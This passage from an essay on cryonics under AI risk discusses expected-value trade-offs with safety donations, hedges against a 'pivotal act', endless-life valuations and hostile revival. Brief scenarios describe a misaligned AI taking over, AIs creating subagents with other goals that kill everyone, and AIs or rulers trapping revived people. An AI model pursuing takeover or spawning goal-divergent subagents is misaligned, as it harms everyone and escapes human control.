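The essay's most important practical claim is that money would be better spent on reducing the risk from AI if it could do so significantly, but that most people can't buy a "serious change" to the future at any price. For a selfish buyer, this is a good argument. With d = 0.3, r = 0.25 and c = 0.9, cryonics adds 0.75 percentage points to your own chance of a good future. To get the same benefit for yourself by making AI safer, you would have to lower c by about one percentage point, which almost nobody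 can do.

But someone who counts every life equally would need to lower c by only a little more than a trillionth to save as many lives in expectation, because the benefit is spread over eight billion people. A small donation to effective safety work could plausibly do that. So cryonics under high AI risk is easiest to defend as something you buy for yourself or your family, with money you would otherwise have spent on yourselves.

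### Could preservation slow the race?

In the discussion of Randall's charge, one commenter suggested that a society more committed to life might give AI researchers less reason to race. Another replied that wanting to live forever can just as easily make people race. They quoted someone on Twitter who thought AGI had only a small chance of sparing us and curing ageing, but that a cure in their lifetime was even less likely without it.

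In an essay in *Preserving Hope*, the newsletter of the Brain Preservation Foundation, Zeleznikow-Johnston turns the suggestion into an argument that preservation could reduce existential risk. According to the Cryonics Society, he argues that if dying people had a plausible way to reach future medicine, society would feel less pressure to speed up dangerous AI in search of immediate cures. He supports this with the surveys of neuroscientists and doctors. The Cryonics Society calls the essay speculative commentary.

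The argument depends on how well preservation works. Suppose someone cares only about living to see a good future. If AGI comes fast, they have a 10% chance of dying first and a 50% chance of catastrophe. If it comes slowly and carefully, they have a 50% chance of dying first but only a 30% chance of catastrophe. Without preservation, their chance of seeing a good future is 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% in the fast case and 0.5 × 0.7 = 35% in the slow case, so they prefer the fast one. Preservation helps more in the slow case because they are more likely to need it. Let r be the chance that, if they die first and there is no catastrophe, preservation allows them to be revived. In this example, preservation changes their preference only if r is above one third. At r = 0.25 they still prefer the fast case, though by a much smaller margin.

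A similar limit applies to people who want to save everyone. About 60 million people die every year. Even if all of them were preserved, three quarters would still be lost at r = 0.25, so a year's delay would still look terrible. In practice, very few people have signed up. Companies and governments also race for money and power, which preservation does nothing about, and someone who has signed up may still want AGI soon, to shorten the wait. The argument is therefore better as a reason to improve preservation and make it common than as a claim about how it affects AI risk today.

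### Two hedges

Roy has also suggested ways for records of people to survive an AI disaster or efforts to prevent one. Posting as Mati_Roy, they considered how lifelogs might be affected by a "pivotal act", a drastic step that stops anyone from building dangerous AI. If the act meant destroying a lot of computer hardware, an electromagnetic pulse might wipe out hard drives along with the AI chips. In futures where a lifelog is useful, it would then be more likely to have had to survive a pulse. Roy added that preparing for a pulse is worth less if destroying hardware would make extinction more likely.

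This hedge helps only if somebody carries out the act and stops the AI without killing everyone. The pulse also has to reach your archive, and a later civilisation has to be able to rebuild you from the recordings, which is doubtful without a brain. But the precaution is inexpensive. A pulse doesn't erase optical discs, so the Blu-ray copies that Roy recommended for Backup Day would already provide much of this protection, as long as somebody could still build a machine to read them.

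The other idea is to stream all of humanity's information into space, in the hope that aliens will reconstruct us and defend us against a misaligned superintelligence from Earth. A follow-up comment noted that finding the aliens first would help, because we could then aim the signal. Another suggested that hostile alien AIs would mostly ignore the information, while friendly ones would put it to good use.

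The idea's one clear strength is that a signal travels at the speed of light, so an AI that takes over later can never catch up with it. But somebody has to be listening, able to decode the signal, and kind. The signal also has to contain enough to rebuild a person, and since nobody can yet read out a whole human brain, it would consist of genomes, lifelogs and libraries. The hope of defence is weaker still, because if the nearest helpful civilisation is 1,000 light years away, its help would take at least 2,000 years to arrive.

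## Endless lives, hostile revival and who controls the future

The value of a chance of revival depends on the life that follows. Roy claims to prefer an endless life of torture to any finite life, however good. Most people would not share this preference, and the difference matters for one of the main objections to cryonics, that someone might revive you and make you suffer.

### Loops and Jupiter brains

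Posting as Mati_Roy, Roy described one "hypothesis" about their own preferences, in which a life that loops gains no value from the repeats. A life loops when it becomes indistinguishable from an earlier state of itself and then replays exactly as before. Roy gives the repeats no value because nothing new happens in them, so a 100-year loop that runs forever is worth 100 years. Their supporting intuition is that someone inside the loop couldn't tell how many times it had repeated.

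That intuition doesn't prove much. A patient with severe amnesia can't tell how many good afternoons they have had either, and many people would still want them to have another. If repeats count for nothing, that must also be true of pain, so a billion exact repeats of an hour of agony would be no worse than going through it once.

Roy also requires that identity survive, which for them means that past memories are kept or "at least integrated in some ways". The information that makes up the person then keeps growing, and so does the matter needed to store it. Anyone who lives forever will therefore one day be a Jupiter brain, a mind that uses as much matter as a giant planet. (Roy has a name for something larger still, a "Hubble brain". A commenter pointed out that it would take 15 billion years to finish one thought.)

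One commenter objected that an endless life doesn't need a complete record, because learning condenses memories into general models that could stay a manageable size even over astronomical timescales. Preventing value drift, the gradual change of a person's values, might take a lot of extra resources, but the commenter doubted that people should want to prevent it. Roy replied that their own point was about identity, since you could keep the same values while forgetting your whole life. They added that keeping your values usually helps you achieve them, and that most people probably want to keep their fundamental values. The commenter answered that the first reason fails in a world run by an all-powerful AI, which can decide which behavior to reward and could also keep people sane while their values drift.

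A mind needs very little memory to avoid exact repeats. With *n* bits it has 2ⁿ possible states, so 333 bits are enough for 10¹⁰⁰ different moments. Remembering those moments takes much more space. If every century of memories needed another 1.4-kilogram brain, a person would reach the mass of Jupiter after roughly 10²⁹ years, though compression could delay this enormously. But a mind of fixed size must eventually return to a state it has been in before, with no memory that anything happened in between. Roy therefore seems right that, on their view of identity, an endless life requires endless growth, though the commenter is right that the growth could be very slow.

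In the same note, Roy wondered whether some lives that never repeat might also have finite value. Someone who counts the natural numbers forever always reaches a new number but follows the same simple pattern. If each year of counting were worth half as much as the year before, an eternity of it would be worth only twice as much as the first year. The value has to shrink fast enough for the total to be finite, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on adds up to infinity. Roy had barely evaluated this idea and called it "pretty far" from their views until then.

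A commenter suggested measuring novelty by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that could output the whole history of your mind. This works well for loops and counting, which short programs can generate, but badly for noise. Truly random static would score extremely high, while static from a generator with a 256-bit seed would score very low, although nobody watching could tell them apart.

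### Endless torture

Roy writes that they "(claim that I) prefer" endless torture to any finite life. Roy seems to use the brackets to acknowledge that the preference might change under torture. People have tried to change Roy's mind by describing worse and worse tortures. Roy answers that the worst possible torture seems static, perhaps a loop of a few seconds, so an eternity of it wouldn't count as immortality. To count, the torture would have to keep changing, and the victim would have to remember it. If endless simple patterns also have finite value, the torture would need to be "more creative" too.

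One commenter concluded that endless suffering would have to be relatively mild, because only one state is the most painful and variety is interesting. But a large mind could have an enormous number of states that are almost as painful. Another commenter imagined a superintelligent devil that keeps enlarging the parts of the victim's brain that feel pain, so that every second is worse than the last. Someone else suggested that a victim whose brain can change would eventually adapt, but Roy seems to have replied that the brain could also change in ways that never dull the pain. Roy's conditions therefore don't make the torture bearable, and Roy doesn't claim that they do.

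Roy's preferences between finite lives look ordinary. They guessed that 100 years in a permanent 2020 would be worth somewhere between 101 and 200 years in a permanent 1900, assuming finite lives have value at all. So comfort matters to Roy only when both lives are finite, and they don't explain why an endless option should make it irrelevant.

### Waking up in a trap

Robert Ettinger, the physics teacher who first seriously proposed cryonics, argued in 1964 that frozen people who are unlucky will simply stay dead. If so, signing up can't leave you worse off, apart from the cost, and might leave you much better off. Daniel Story (2024), in *Cryonics: Traps and Transformations*, objects that you might wake up in a trap, a life that has permanently stopped being worth living and that you can't end. Future humans or a superintelligent AI might keep you alive for agonizing research, because people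 from the past would be rare. Or a company might run you as an upload at 10,000 times normal speed, in a virtual world whose residents are not allowed to die. If this went on for 50 years, you would live through 500,000 years of unbearable tedium.

Story doesn't estimate how likely this is. To refute the claim that cryonics carries no risk, he only needs traps to be a realistic possibility. Cryonics might still be a good gamble, but he thinks it may be too early to say.

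Few authors had raised the problem before. One was Thau, whose *Cryonics for all?* (2020) asks whether governments should fund, encourage or even require cryonics. A requirement would make traps a more serious concern, because it would also preserve people who would rather stay dead than take the risk.

LessWrong users have argued about hostile revival for years. A common reply is that a misaligned AI would have no reason to revive anyone. It would want the atoms in a preserved brain, or the space the brain takes up, and if it needed workers it could make new minds that didn't object. Another reply is that in an ordinary dystopia, war and collapse would interrupt the supply of liquid nitrogen and destroy the preserved people before anyone could revive them. This reply is weaker for chemically fixed brains. Fixation is attractive because the brains can survive such interruptions, but this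 also leaves people available to whoever takes over.

Other commenters described beings that would have a motive for hostile revival. A future society might punish people for things that are normal today, such as eating meat, much as some people now might want to see a slaveholder suffer. A dictator might control the AI. Developers might also only partly succeed in making an AI friendly, so that it cares about the state people are in but not in the way they would like. Another concern was that someone would have to be the first person revived experimentally. One participant who had called the idea absurd changed their mind during the discussion, though they still couldn't put a probability on it.

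Someone proposed listing the warning signs of a terrible future in advance and asking to be taken out of storage if they appear. This could work if things go wrong slowly, but it would fail against an AI that turns on people suddenly, which is how Roy expects a misaligned AI to behave.

The objection assumes that death is not the worst possible fate. Story considers this uncontroversial and notes that all the major philosophical accounts of why death is bad allow for it. Roy disagrees when the suffering is endless. For someone with Roy's preference, an endless hostile revival is better than staying dead, so the chance of one is a reason to sign up.

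However, Story's virtual world shuts down after 50 years, and Roy's stated preference doesn't settle whether 500,000 terrible years are better than none. Roy has called it plausible that finite lives have no value, in which case those years are no worse than death. But if pain counts against a finite life in the usual way, Roy should worry about a long but finite trap as much as anyone else.

For most people, the size of the risk matters a lot. Suppose you have a 5% chance of a good revival and think a trap would be 100 times as bad as a good revival would be good. A 0.05% chance of a trap would then cancel the benefit. The arguments about motives suggest that traps are unlikely, but they can't show that the risk is below 0.05%. Someone who fears torture much more than death can reasonably decline cryonics even if they expect it to work.

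### What infinite value does to a decision

If an endless life is infinitely valuable, a one-in-a-trillion chance of it has the same infinite expected value as a 50% chance. Expected value alone then can't rank cryonics against AI safety work, or against anything else that might lead to an endless life. A satirical Effective Altruism Forum post by philp uses the same reasoning to justify a £4 oat latte, which might keep you alert enough to reduce existential risk. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* points out a similar flaw in Pascal's argument for believing in God: several religions promise infinite rewards, so those rewards aren't a reason to choose one religion over another.

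The infinity goes away if endless life has no chance at all, but any probability above zero brings it back. If the yearly risk of death never falls below one in a million, the chance of living forever is exactly zero and the average lifespan is at most a million years. To have a real chance of living forever, you would need the risk to shrink fast enough that the risks of all future years add up to a finite number, and an unlimited supply of matter for your growing memory. Both seem very unlikely, but it's hard to be certain that they are impossible.

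Another rule is to choose whichever option gives you the highest probability of an endless life. Roy has not proposed this rule, so the rest of this paragraph is this report's own analysis. Even for someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely, cryonics can raise their own chance of reaching a good future more than any safety work they could fund. If everyone who reaches that future has the same chance of living forever, that chance scales both options equally and doesn't change which one is better. Under this rule, nearly everyone would choose cryonics for themselves. If they also care how many other people get to live forever, safety work can easily be the better choice.

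Under the rule, you should also give up a wonderful century for an extra one-in-a-billion chance of living forever. And if you shared Roy's preference, you would have to count an AI that tortures you forever as a success. Parts of Roy's ranking of ways to live longer fit the rule. Research on "modal immortality" is just a few places below cryonics, although it's a very long shot. Roy calls sleeping less to experience more "not really important in the long run", which fits because a few extra waking hours add nothing to an infinite total. The rest of the list would suit anyone who wanted a long life.

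Roy has complained that "Pascal mugging" has become a "semantic stop sign", a phrase people use to end a discussion instead of thinking about it. The term describes arguments that demand action because of a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. Roy thinks people now apply it to anything with a large payoff, and asks why they don't accuse every start-up of mugging its investors. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* supports the complaint, noting that people sometimes forget the probability must also be very small. *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* describes the same habit among LessWrong readers, who dismissed an argument for caring about insects as a mugging.

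Roy is right about ordinary cryonics. A 5% chance of many more years of life is a gamble like a start-up, and you can weigh it against its price. But if the payoff is infinite, the probability no longer matters, and people rightly distrust Pascal's mugging for this reason.

### If everyone owned an AI

Revival also depends on who controls advanced AI. Writing as Mati_Roy, they imagined a scenario in which developers learn to align AIs with any values, and these AIs are slightly smarter than people and slightly cheaper to run. Companies sell them because each has an incentive to, even if they would all prefer that nobody did. Most buyers then hand their AI everything they own and let it decide how much to invest, how many copies of itself to run and how much its owner can spend. In this scenario, owners can use money to buy intelligence, which earns them more money.

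Roy sketches three outcomes. In the best, coordination is easy and takes few resources, and the result is utopia. In the second, people coordinate about as well as they do now, and this is good enough. In the third, each AI does better by defecting, whatever the others do. For example, two owners might get 10 each if both cooperate, while a lone defector gets 12 and leaves the other with nothing. If both defect, they get 1 each. Roy imagines AIs that create subagents with other goals to gain an advantage, until the subagents take over and kill everyone, with the cooperators dying slightly sooner than the defectors.

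Coordination could also fail without any misaligned AI. Wars might use up everything that people could have lived on. Or it might be better to save energy for a colder universe, where computing is cheaper, and nobody might agree to wait. (The aestivation hypothesis is the idea that advanced civilisations are already doing this.)

Roy isn't confident that either of the better outcomes would happen, and so leans towards keeping the intelligence concentrated and deciding how to use it through some mechanism that combines people's values. Their main reason is that power may be impossible to pool again once everyone has a share. They compare this to giving money to a poor country whose residents can't coordinate. A donor could put the money directly into a shared fund, for instance for research on a local disease.

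Whoever runs the concentrated system could ignore the mechanism, and nobody else would be strong enough to stop them. Roy's point about irreversibility also applies, because a ruler with all the intelligence may never give it back. A group that can't coordinate may also fail to agree on how to combine its values. The stakes are high for preserved people, who can't vote or defend themselves. A good ruler could revive all of them, but a vindictive one could create the traps Story fears, and there would be no rival to rescue anyone.

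Roy doesn't seem settled on concentration. In another note they floated a "crazy idea", an AI that could have almost any goals but would strictly respect libertarian rights. A commenter replied that it could legally claim the whole universe apart from Earth, the Moon and possibly Mars. In response, Roy proposed dividing the universe among existing beings before anyone builds the AI.

### Life after AGI

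When someone asked what Roy would do once AGI exists, Roy first wanted to say that they would think for a long time, keep their options open and avoid changing their mind in ways they didn't understand. But Roy noticed that advice on how to live is economically valuable, so by their own definition an AGI could work it out better or more cheaply. Perhaps Roy could do whatever they liked while AIs did the thinking. Roy ended with "I don't know", and expected mainly to watch how the world unfolds and listen to the AGIs. If AGI only meant AI that beats humans at well-defined tasks, Roy's answer would be alignment research, "assuming it's not 'die'".

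Roy thought people might still do some useful work. A person has to eat anyway, so their work only has to be worth the extra calories it uses, though Roy wondered whether even those might be better used to run AIs. Restrepo (2025) reaches a related conclusion in an economic model where wages after AGI approach the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. *What will remain for people to do* adds that machines might not do every task even if they were better at all of them.

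Roy's definition of AGI leaves out a few things that aren't tasks, including the memories in human brains and the value of experimenting on humans. Both would give someone a reason to revive a person from the past. A historian might want the memories and treat the person well, but Story expects a trap because someone might want to experiment on the person instead.

Roy also worries that people will value life less once technology can make minds and bodies as good as ours. People who constantly copy, delete and enslave AI minds may become more willing to do the same to human ones. This is a hypothesis, and the opposite could happen if people came to see AI minds as worth protecting. If it is right, it would matter a lot to uploads, who would be as easy to copy and delete as any AI. Roy has asked whether it would be fine to shut down clones of your own mind if you had edited them not to care,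 and admitted that it "still feels icky".

Roy is more cheerful about space. They realised that they had been intuitively expecting humanity to start settling the stars in 75 to 500 years. For an upload running at 10,000 times normal speed, a wait of two centuries would feel like two million years. Roy doesn't count time in biostasis as lived time, so if they were preserved and civilisation waited for a colder universe, they might see the settlement of the cosmos finished within a few decades of their own experience.
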